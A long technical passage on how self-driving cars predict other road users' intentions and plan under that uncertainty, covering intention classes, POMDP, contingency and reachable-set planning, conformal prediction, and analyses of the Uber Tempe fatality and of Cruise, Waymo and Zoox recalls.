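- *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether the reasoning of a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, agrees with its path. It sorts the written decisions into speed and direction categories to make sure that its 150 test cases cover a wide range.
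- *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes the car's plan with separate labels for speed, direction and lane, each with a start and end time. A plan might be to keep speed for 0.9 seconds and then accelerate.

*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether such labels improve the path. Its model first writes a label such as "decelerate" and "go straight", then the car's positions for the next five seconds. An earlier version of the paper compared three conditions on difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings: no label, a label predicted by the model, and the true label, which software computes from the recorded future. The figures are final displacement errors in metres, and model size is in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

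| Model size | No label | Predicted label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4.02 | 3.62 | 2.47 |
| 4 billion | 3.64 | 3.49 | 2.38 |
| 9 billion | 3.62 | 3.49 | 2.38 |

Knowing the true label cuts the error by about a third, so the classes are useful for forecasting a path. But the model has to predict the label, and predicted labels provide only a small part of that benefit. Their gain also shrinks from 0.40 m in the smallest model to 0.13 m in the largest, which suggests that larger models can infer much of the same information without outputting a label.

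Direction was easy to predict, and the main difficulty was predicting speed. This is probably because a self-driving car knows its own route, so the result may not apply to other drivers, whose routes are unknown.

Zheng and colleagues also tried finer speed labels. The training data contained four speed patterns with one label for the whole five-second path, and 221 with one label per second. Finer labels reduced the error when they were correct, but the model predicted them much less reliably, so one label for the whole path worked best.

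For the smallest model, a short label also worked better than long, free-form reasoning. The label reduced the final error from 4.02 m to 3.62 m, while the reasoning reduced it to 3.93 m. For the largest model, the two worked almost equally well.

A named class also lets developers check whether the model's predicted path matches it. Zheng and colleagues found that the two matched about 91% of the time after ordinary training. In one mismatch, the model output "accelerate" at a green light but produced a path that was almost stationary. Further training that rewarded only path quality reduced the agreement to 88.5%, and adding a reward for consistency raised it to 98.8%.

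The better agreement had little effect on the quality of the driving plan. On Waymo's test, which scores plans using people's ratings, the overall score rose only from 8.01 to 8.05, and the score on the hardest scenes fell from 7.15 to 7.03. Even perfect agreement with the label doesn't guarantee a good plan, because the model may have chosen the wrong label.

Models without language or named classes remain competitive. The planner RAP scored 8.04 on the same test, against 8.08 for the best version of DriveMA, and 93.8 on another benchmark, NAVSIM, against DriveMA's 91.2. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) notes that good results on recorded data do not necessarily carry over to tests in which the model controls the car and its actions affect what happens next.

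For other road users, some researchers have replaced directions with classes that describe how two road users affect each other. *IMPACT* (2025) uses "nearby", "ignore", "overtaking" and "yielding". It avoids a longer list partly because, as noted earlier, rare classes have too few examples. With only "interactive" and "ignore", very different movements would share a label. The four classes add information that "left" and "straight" don't give. For example, two oncoming drivers may both be about to turn left across the self-driving car's path, but perhaps only one of them will wait.

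## Choosing a safe manoeuvre when the intention is uncertain

A self-driving car is about to turn left at a junction where traffic drives on the right and no signal stops oncoming cars. An oncoming car approaches in a lane marked for going straight or turning left. If it goes straight, it will cross the self-driving car's path. If it turns left, the two cars will pass without meeting. The predictor assigns a 90% probability to turning left and 10% to going straight.

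The self-driving car is travelling at 5 m/s and is 10 m from the edge of the oncoming lane. At that speed it will enter the lane 2 seconds from now and leave it 3.6 seconds from now. The oncoming car is 25 m from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s, so if it goes straight it will arrive in 2.5 seconds, while the self-driving car is still in its lane. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, ranks the unprotected left turn as the most demanding for safety.

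### Acting on the likeliest class

The simplest planner treats the most probable class as certain. Here that class is "left", so the self-driving car goes, and in one out of ten such encounters it drives into the path of a car going straight.

*Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) describes how planning for only the most likely intention can fail, even when the planner keeps updating its estimate. A car approaches a pedestrian who has a 51% probability of staying on the pavement and a 49% probability of crossing. The planner acts on the more likely intention and accelerates. A moment later the pedestrian starts to turn, and the probability of crossing rises to 65%. The planner now brakes, but the car is going too fast to stop in time.

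Some recent planners still act on the most likely class, with safeguards. The planner in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates a collision probability for each of straight, left and right, then uses only the one for the most likely class. If that probability is above 1%, the planner stops the car short of the conflict. Xu and colleagues argue that a weighted average over the classes can understate the risk from an unlikely but dangerous one.

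In the left-turn scene, though, averaging the collision probability over the classes is more cautious than using only the most likely class. Suppose going would cause a collision half the time if the oncoming car went straight, and never if it turned left. With a 10% chance that it goes straight, the average is 5%, so the car waits, whereas it would go if it considered only the left turn. Xu and colleagues rely on their estimate of the other car's position becoming less certain when two classes have similar probabilities, such as 45% and 50%, which widens the safety margin. That helps less when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, or while the predicted positions for both manoeuvres are still nearly the same.

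### Weighing the costs

A planner can instead calculate the expected cost of each action over all the classes. Let waiting cost 1 and a crash cost 1,000, and let p be the probability that going leads to a crash. Going has an expected cost of 1,000p and waiting costs 1, so the car should wait whenever

1,000p > 1, or p > 0.1%.

At a probability of 10%, going has an expected loss of 100 and the car clearly has to wait. A planner needs the separate classes and their probabilities to calculate this, so it could not do so from INTENT's blended path alone.

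The 0.1% threshold applies if every conflict ends in a crash. If the oncoming driver would brake in time in half of the conflicts, the car could accept a 0.2% chance of "straight". But 1,000 is a low estimate of how many times worse a crash is than waiting. If waiting takes five seconds, it makes a crash only as bad as 83 minutes of delay. If a crash were a million times worse than waiting, the threshold would be 0.0001%.

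Designers choose these numbers and can make them vary with the situation. In *PORCA* (2018), a planner for driving among pedestrians, the penalty for hitting someone is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed. The penalty is 500 when the car is stationary and 4,500 at 2 m/s, so the planner accepts less risk at higher speeds.

### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

With a threshold of 0.1%, it matters little whether "left" is the most probable class. What matters is whether the probability of "straight" is really 0.05% or 1%. Take 10,000 approaches in which the oncoming car seems almost certain to turn left, and suppose that 100 of the cars go straight. Three invented predictors all name "left" every time, so each is 99% accurate:

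| Predictor | Stated chance of "straight" | Times the car goes | Crashes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% every time | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| B | 1% every time | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.05% in 8,000 cases, 4.8% in 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 | 6,000 |

Accuracy does not distinguish predictors A, B and C. A is overconfident, and a planner that relies on it does ten times worse than one that always waits. B is calibrated but does not differentiate between approaches, so the car never goes. C is calibrated and also separates the safer approaches from the riskier ones.

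Few published predictors have evidence of calibration this precise. Even CARE's average calibration gap of 2.3 percentage points in familiar conditions is 23 times the threshold. Its errors near 0% and 100% may be smaller than that average, but someone would have to measure them.

Checking takes a lot of data. Suppose the true rate of "straight" among the cases where the planner would go is 0.1%. The chance of seeing none in n independent cases is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

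n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 error-free cases are needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. A single error raises the number to about 4,700. The cases have to be separate encounters, since 3,000 video frames of the same ten cars are closer to ten cases than to 3,000. The predictor's confidence must also have been high enough in each case for the car to go. A developer who wants the same assurance for night-time or for a new city needs another 3,000 cases from that setting.

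The highest accuracy in the earlier comparison of turn predictors was 99.71%, or nearly three errors per 1,000 predictions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a crash rate of three per million miles for human drivers in Michigan. By the same formula, a self-driving car would need about a million crash-free miles to show that it crashes less often.

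### Slowing down to learn more

Besides going or waiting, the car could slow down for a second to see whether the oncoming driver starts to steer or carries on at full speed. To evaluate that option, a planner has to account for the information the car will gain during that second.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for such decisions. It treats the other driver's intention as a hidden variable. The planner keeps a probability for each intention, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each observation. For each action a, it adds the immediate cost to the average cost of continuing after every observation z that might follow, and picks the action with the lowest total:

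C(b) = min over a of [ cost(b, a) + γ Σ P(z | b, a) C(b′) ]

Here b is the current belief, b′ is the belief after action a and observation z, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight.

In the left-turn scene, suppose that slowing for a second costs 0.2. By then, 95% of drivers who are turning left have visibly begun to steer, and 0.1% of those going straight have wobbled enough to look the same. If the sensors detect steering, the car goes, and otherwise it waits. Leaving out γ, the costs are:

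- **Go now:** 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.
- **Wait for the oncoming car to pass:** 1.
- **Slow down, then decide:** 0.2 for slowing, 0.1 for the remaining crash risk (0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000) and 0.145 for the 14.5% of cases in which the car has to wait after all, or about 0.45.

Slowing down carries less than half the penalty of waiting. But if 1% of the drivers going straight looked as if they were turning, the chance of a conflict after apparent steering would still be 0.12%. The car would then have to wait whatever it observed, and slowing down first would add a penalty of 0.2 with no benefit. According to the survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), one strength of the method is that the planner gathers information about an intention only when the information is worth having.

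Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues wrote the original paper on the subject, *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (2012), partly in response to a near miss in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, in which one car turned left without giving way to another. In simulations of a car meeting a pedestrian, they compared a planner that acted on the pedestrian's likeliest destination with one that treated the destination as uncertain. Both planners used the same estimates of where the pedestrian was going. Each figure comes from 4,500 runs, and an "accident" means the car came too close to the pedestrian.

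| Setting | Random variation in movement | Likeliest class: accidents, time | Hidden intention: accidents, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | None | 4.8%, 14.8 s | 0%, 14.7 s |
| Road with pavements | None | 2.5%, 7.6 s | 0.3%, 7.7 s |
| Road with pavements | Medium | 6.1%, 8.6 s | 5.9%, 8.6 s |
| Narrow lane between buildings | High | 4.0%, 18.4 s | 3.2%, 21.9 s |

The advantage was large when people moved predictably and almost disappeared when they did not, probably because watching an unpredictable person for another second reveals less. Accelerating was sometimes safer than braking. At the zebra crossing, the pedestrian's two possible routes overlapped until the kerb. When the pedestrian reached it, the hidden-intention planner accelerated to get past before the pedestrian could step out.

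The main obstacle is computation, because the number of possible futures multiplies at each step with every possible action and observation. Bai and colleagues' planner had three actions, about 10³¹ possible observations and a horizon of 90 steps. To make this manageable, it examined only a random sample of futures. It ran three times a second on a golf cart driving at up to 1.5 m/s through a busy campus plaza. In one test, a pedestrian stopped to make a phone call. The cart slowed down even though "standing still" was already the most likely intention, and it accelerated only once little doubt remained.

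### Driving on without committing

Contingency planning gets some of the same benefit with less computation. The planner prepares one path for each class, and all the paths share the same first stretch. The car drives that stretch, then follows the branch that fits what the other driver has done. *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) introduced a planner of this kind for cars that have to drive close to others whose intentions are unknown.

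The self-driving car in the example is 10 m from the oncoming lane. With the half-second delay and gentle braking used earlier, it needs 5.6 m to stop from 5 m/s. It can therefore drive another 4.4 m, which takes almost 0.9 seconds, and still stop before the lane. If the oncoming car has clearly started to turn by then, the self-driving car continues without slowing; otherwise it brakes.

*RACP* (2024) writes the problem as minimising

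cost of the shared stretch + Σ p(class) × cost of the branch for that class.

If the predictor gives "left" a 90% probability, the planner gives most of the weight to the branch in which the self-driving car continues, so the car keeps up its speed along the stretch that all branches share. But as long as the planner also requires every branch to avoid a collision, the probabilities affect only comfort and progress. If the other car goes straight instead, the self-driving car brakes somewhat later than it might have but still stops in time.

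The usual formula's weak point is its assumption that the other driver's intention will be known by the time the plan branches. In the example, the oncoming car will then be about 16 m from the crossing point. One earlier method recognised turns just over 90% of the time at that distance, well short of 99.9%, so a safe planner has to treat "still unclear" as "straight" and stop. *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering* (Taş, Hauser and Stiller, 2018) lets the planner postpone the decision when uncertainty is high. Intentions may also become clear at different times, for example if a pedestrian is also waiting to cross the side road. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) therefore uses several branching times and rules out possibilities one group at a time.

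Most contingency planners make no explicit allowance for areas hidden from the sensors, according to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents one that does. At a simulated junction with a blocked view, this planner got through in 12.5 seconds, while two more cautious planners took about 16.4 and 17.9 seconds. A planner that ignored the hidden area crashed. These results come from a single scenario, so they don't show how often to expect a similar time saving.

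### Guarding against every possible movement

The oncoming driver might do something that fits none of the classes, such as starting to turn and then accelerating straight ahead. A planner can guard against this by calculating a reachable set, which contains every position the other car could occupy at a given time, within limits on its acceleration and steering. A planner that keeps the self-driving car out of this set does not need class probabilities.

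This approach means the self-driving car must wait for much larger gaps. It will be clear of the oncoming lane in 3.6 seconds. At a constant 10 m/s, the oncoming car covers 36 m in that time. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s², it would cover 55 m, so any car within 55 m blocks the turn, even one that is indicating and already slowing down. In steady traffic, a gap that large may not come for a long time.

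One way to shrink the sets is to assume that people obey the law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) first calculates every region another car could reach, then removes those it could reach only by breaking a traffic rule. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, the 55 m in the example shrinks to about 47 m. The guarantee then covers less behaviour too. *SanDRA* (2025) states that its protection against collisions covers only behaviour consistent with the assumed traffic rules and models. If the oncoming car had been in a left-turn-only lane, the planner could have removed "straight" altogether, but it would then have had no protection against a driver who ignored the arrow.

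Another way is to learn each driver's habits. The planner in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) records the accelerations of each nearby car and draws the smallest ellipse that contains them. It uses the ellipse as the limit on the car's future accelerations, and enlarges it when a new one falls outside. It then plans a normal path and a backup path that avoids all the positions the cars could reach within these limits. In simulations and road experiments, this made driving quicker and more comfortable.

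But a driver who has been gentle for ten seconds may still brake hard in the next. Yang and colleagues point out that developers can cover the worst case by including the most extreme accelerations from the start. Since the ellipse never shrinks, that would also remove the advantage of learning.

Planners that use reachable sets usually keep an emergency plan ready. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car begins with a verified path to a safe stop. At each step, the planner looks for a new path that also leaves a safe stop available. If it finds none, the car follows the old one. Gentler braking takes longer, so the planner has to look further ahead, where the reachable sets are bigger. From 10 m/s, stopping takes 2.5 seconds at 4 m/s² and 5 seconds at 2 m/s². Doubling the time quadruples the extra distance another car could gain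 by accelerating. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction sets the safety margin from the predictor's past errors. A developer runs the predictor on recorded cases it was not trained on and sorts the errors by size. With 99 cases, a circle around the predicted position whose radius is the 95th smallest error will contain the next road user's true position with a probability of at least 95%. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) puts such regions around predicted paths and has the planner avoid them, so that whoever uses the planner can choose the probability of staying safe.

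The method works with any predictor, even a bad one, because the margins widen to account for larger errors. However, a developer needs at least 999 cases for a miss rate of 0.1%, and with exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. This assumption fails if the old cases come from daytime streets in one city and the new case comes from a night-time street in another. It also fails if the old cases were recorded while a human was driving, and the self-driving car behaves differently and people respond to that difference.

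Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average across all road users. Out of 100, the margin might contain 84 of the 85 who go straight and only 11 of the 15 who turn. A margin around a single path can also become too large to be useful. If the predictor forecasts "left" and one car in ten goes straight, the 95th smallest of 99 errors comes from a car that went straight. In the earlier junction example that error was 12.8 m, and a circle of that radius covers both roads.

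*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) adjusts the margins during the drive. Such methods widen the margin after a miss and narrow it after a success, which keeps the long-run share of misses near its target even when conditions change. Meeting that long-run target does not guarantee the safety of the first person the car meets after a change. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the approach "provably safe", but the proof holds only if its assumptions do.

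### Do intention estimates improve the driving?

Researchers test these planners by letting them control a simulated car. Bai and colleagues compared their hidden-intention planner with a controller that reacted only to the distance of the nearest pedestrian. In more than 10,000 trials, the planner had near misses in 0.4% of runs, compared with 1.9% for the reactive controller. The planner also arrived sooner, in 38.6 seconds rather than 48.4, and changed speed about 20% less, so it braked less often or less hard.

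At a simulated crossroads without signals, Xu and colleagues' planner had no collisions. A planner that treated a single forecast as certain collided in 36% of trials, and another that limited the probability of collision while searching for a path collided in 10%. The latter type can fail to find any path when uncertainty is large, because the clearance it requires no longer fits on the road. In *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2025), which tested four planners over 60 scenarios, two that searched ahead while treating other road users' intentions as hidden avoided collisions in 93% and about 98% of runs, while the weakest managed 62%. All these comparisons are against simple planners that are easy to beat.

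Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, asked how much a planner would gain if its predictions were perfect. They tested several planners in 1,118 simulated scenes based on real recordings, with other vehicles reacting to the car in the simulation. Each planner's score, from 0 to 100, combines collisions, progress, comfort and compliance with speed limits.

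| Planner | Its usual predictions | Perfect predictions | No predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.3 | Not tested | 40.3 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 81.0 | 81.2 | 51.1 |
| DIPP | 77.7 | 79.0 | 56.9 |
| DTPP | 68.2 | 64.0 | 54.8 |

The planners did much worse without predictions, but perfect predictions hardly helped, and they made DTPP worse. The best planner in the table assumes that everyone else keeps a constant velocity. Planners also need suitable manoeuvres to choose from, because a forecast that the oncoming car will turn left doesn't help a planner that hasn't considered going. On 80 harder scenes, such as driving around parked vehicles or changing lanes in dense traffic, PDM-Closed scored only 41.9. Distelzweig and colleagues raised this to 63.7 by giving it more varied manoeuvres to choose from, without improving the predictor.

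### Waiting too long

A car that always waits would never cause this crash, but it would also never turn left in busy traffic. A cautious system can also be unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 91 versions of the unprotected left turn, running each three times in simulation. Autoware was extremely cautious before the conflict in 66% of runs and aggressive in 10%, and it still collided in 2.6%. When another vehicle turned left across Autoware's path instead, Autoware collided in 56% of runs. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose many high-risk cases, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving, but they do show that hesitation at a junction is poor evidence that a system has understood it.

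One cause of overcaution is the assumption that other people will carry on regardless of what the self-driving car does. In a steady stream of oncoming traffic, every forecast then shows a conflict if the car moves, so it never does. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. Human drivers solve it by edging forward, which may prompt someone to slow down and let them through. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes earlier work that models the encounter as a game in which one driver can turn or wait and the other can keep going or slow down. They may crash if the first turns and the second keeps going, and both lose time if the first waits and the second slows down.

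Planners can include these reactions by forecasting what others will do for each movement the car might make. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, built a planner of this type and compared it with four others that used the same underlying predictor. In an unprotected left turn across dense simulated traffic, with both cooperative and uncooperative drivers, the results were:

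| How the planner forecasts other drivers | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Several reactions to each possible movement, with probabilities that change as the encounter develops | 0% | 5% |
| Several futures, ignoring the car's own plan | 5% | 15% |
| Reactions to the car's previous plan only | 5% | 10% |
| Only the likeliest reaction to each movement | 10% | 20% |
| Several reactions, with fixed probabilities | 10% | 30% |

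Each planner had 20 runs, so 5% is one run, and a planner with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to 14%. The ranking is therefore weak evidence at best. But it fits the argument against relying on the most likely class, since the planner that considered only the most likely reaction did worse than the top three on both measures.

Counting on other people to react is also dangerous. When the car merged from a slip road, the planner that ignored the car's influence on other drivers took 11.5 seconds on average and collided in 10% of runs. The three simpler planners that allowed for reactions took 7.5 to 9.1 seconds but collided in 15% to 25% of runs, because some drivers did not give way as predicted. Mustafa and colleagues' planner took 8.3 seconds and had no collisions.

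Other drivers' reactions to the car also affect how accurate the class probabilities are. A predictor that is well calibrated on recordings of drivers meeting an ordinary car may be wrong about drivers who meet one that creeps forward at every junction. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains the model that predicts the car's own path in a simulation where the surrounding traffic responds to it, and reports up to 27% fewer collisions on one dataset and up to 80% fewer on another. In the left-turn scene, the car can safely try edging forward as long as it stays out of the oncoming lane, since it can still stop if the other driver keeps going.

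## Crashes and recalls in which a self-driving car mispredicted someone

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental software, was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with a human operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road.

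The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, used Uber's data to reconstruct those forecasts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### What the software predicted for Herzberg

Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant unknown. These object classes describe what something is, while INTENT's classes describe how it moves. In the table, a through lane is a lane for traffic going straight. The last column, calculated from the times of the class changes, shows how much of Herzberg's past movement the software could use.

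| Seconds before impact | Object class | Predicted path | Usable history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | 0.3 s |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane | Lost at each switch |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
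| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | 0.1 s |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's own lane | None |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's own lane | 1.0 s |

The SUV was in the right-hand lane, so the software did not treat Herzberg as an obstacle until 1.5 seconds before the impact. For at least 1.7 of the last 5.2 seconds, plus part of the period when its classification of her kept changing, it predicted that she would stay still.

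In the NTSB's table, "static" is the default Uber's software used when it had no velocity or goal for an object, and Herzberg was walking the whole time. The word has a slightly different meaning in INTENT.

### How each change of class erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was to travel along the lane. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The class "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that an object reclassified as "other" would stay where it was.

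At 4.2 seconds before the impact, the software had been tracking an unknown object for a second. Reclassifying the object as a vehicle left the software with only one usable position. Velocity can't be calculated from a single position, so the software could not distinguish a person walking across the road from a stationary object. The constant-velocity predictor described earlier would probably have forecast the crossing if it had received all of Herzberg's positions.

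The lost history does not explain every error. The software continuously classified Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, so it had up to a second of her movement to use. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 1.4 m towards the SUV's lane in that second, yet the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her recorded movement.

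Even with the correct object class, the software might not have predicted the crossing. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's velocity, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally placed Herzberg fully in the SUV's path, but as a cyclist riding along the lane. It detected the danger from her position, while still predicting her direction of travel incorrectly.

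A predictor could avoid these resets by keeping a probability for each object class, as INTENT does for each class of movement. A change from 55% "vehicle" to 55% "bicycle" would then adjust the forecast instead of restarting it.

### Why the SUV did not brake in time

When the lidar first detected Herzberg, the SUV was about 100 m from the point of impact. A gentle stop from 20 m/s takes 60 m, as calculated earlier, so the software had about two seconds to work out that she was crossing. By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the SUV was about 22 m away. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the SUV needed 27 m to stop, even if it braked immediately.

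The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit Herzberg. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the start of that second would have cut the speed at the point of impact to about 17 mph.

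Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the prediction error, as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber for poorly managing the software's known limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

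Uber's new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and no longer delays emergency braking. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a later version. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that moment. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the new version contained other changes, so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

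### Recalls that involve a wrong prediction

In the US, companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report.

The recall reports below involve, or probably involve, a mistake about what another road user would do. None includes a movement class such as static or straight, so the third column is inferred.

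| Recall | Assumption that failed | Closest movement class | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023: articulated bus | The hidden front of a bus keeps moving | Straight, with the wrong speed | Not described |
| Waymo, 2024: towed pickup | A vehicle moves the way it points | Possibly a turn instead of straight | Not described |
| Zoox, May 2025: car at a driveway | A car edging forward will pull out | Straight instead of static | Not described |
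| Waymo, December 2025: school buses | A stopped bus needs the robotaxi to move | Static, with the wrong reason for stopping | Staying stopped now takes priority over clearing the way |
| Zoox, December 2025: lane crossings | A standing vehicle is double-parked | Static, with the wrong reason for stopping | Not described |

### A bus with a hidden front and a pickup facing backwards

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drove into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about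 10 mph, according to The Robot Report, but nobody was hurt.

Unlike Uber's software, which had discarded useful history, Cruise's relied on history that was out of date. The rear section was in full view and slowing down, and the software should have given this more weight than a guess about a section the car could no longer detect. In The Star's *GM's Cruise recalls 300 self-driving vehicles to update software after bus crash* (2023), Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable". The mistake was about speed, so correctly labelling the bus "straight" would not have helped the planner.

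Waymo's 2024 recall followed two collisions in which its cars mispredicted the direction a towed pickup would travel. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone.

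Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the company's software may have wrongly predicted the motion of vehicles towed in this way. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. The software probably expected the pickup to move in the direction suggested by its body or wheels, though Waymo does not describe the path the software predicted.

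The pickup's positions would have been a better guide than its orientation. Its centre was moving straight down the road, so a predictor that calculates heading from successive positions, as INTENT does, would probably have classified it as going straight. A similar mismatch caused the labelling errors that Gadzhiev and Morochko found.

The second collision shows a risk of running the same software in every car. Two human drivers would be unlikely to misjudge the same pickup in the same way within minutes of each other. Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles, all of which could have made this mistake.

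### Expecting a driver to pull out

On 8 April 2025, a car in Las Vegas drove from a driveway toward the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. Zoox said in a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car. But the other driver stopped at the side of the road, and the robotaxi hit the car despite braking hard.

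Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls this an "inaccurately confident prediction". A driver edging out of a driveway may go or stop, and the software apparently gave too little weight to stopping. Its forecast that the car would enter the robotaxi's lane led the robotaxi to steer towards the place where the other driver stopped, even though that forecast may seem cautious. A planner that prepared for both outcomes would have had a reason to brake without steering to the right.

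Zoox concluded from simulations that the fault mattered only above 40 mph. A gentle stop with a half-second delay takes about 49 m at 40 mph but 21 m at 25 mph, so a slower car has more chance to correct a wrong forecast. Zoox's recall report describes another car that "incrementally encroaches", but its public statement describes one "quickly approaching". A quick approach would make the software's forecast more reasonable.

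Wrong predictions can also endanger people behind the car by making it brake unnecessarily. Zoox reported that in San Francisco in April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind one of its test cars and crossed from the left of the lane to the right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the back of the car. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another Zoox car braked too hard for a cyclist alongside, and a motorcycle hit it. Zoox does not say whether a wrong prediction caused that braking. The two crashes injured the motorcyclists, according to Claims Journal (2025).

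Cruise's cars sometimes braked unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up close behind them. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists wrong predictions of the vehicle's or cyclist's path as one of three possible reasons. The others are less precise sensor data at close range and mistaken reactions to something ahead. Cruise updated its perception, prediction and planning software, but did not say which reason applied to which crash.

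### Misjudging vehicles that are standing still

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an update that changed how its software predicted "the intended behavior of other agents". Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. After the update, the software sometimes classified a robotaxi as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the robotaxi drove on.

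Of the recalls, this one is the closest to a mistake about intention. A bus letting children off and a bus waiting to get past can both stand still for a minute. The software probably mistook the first for the second in some cases, though Waymo does not give that much detail. With the fix Waymo describes, a robotaxi should stay stopped even if the software misjudges what the bus driver wants to do, which a better predictor alone would not ensure.

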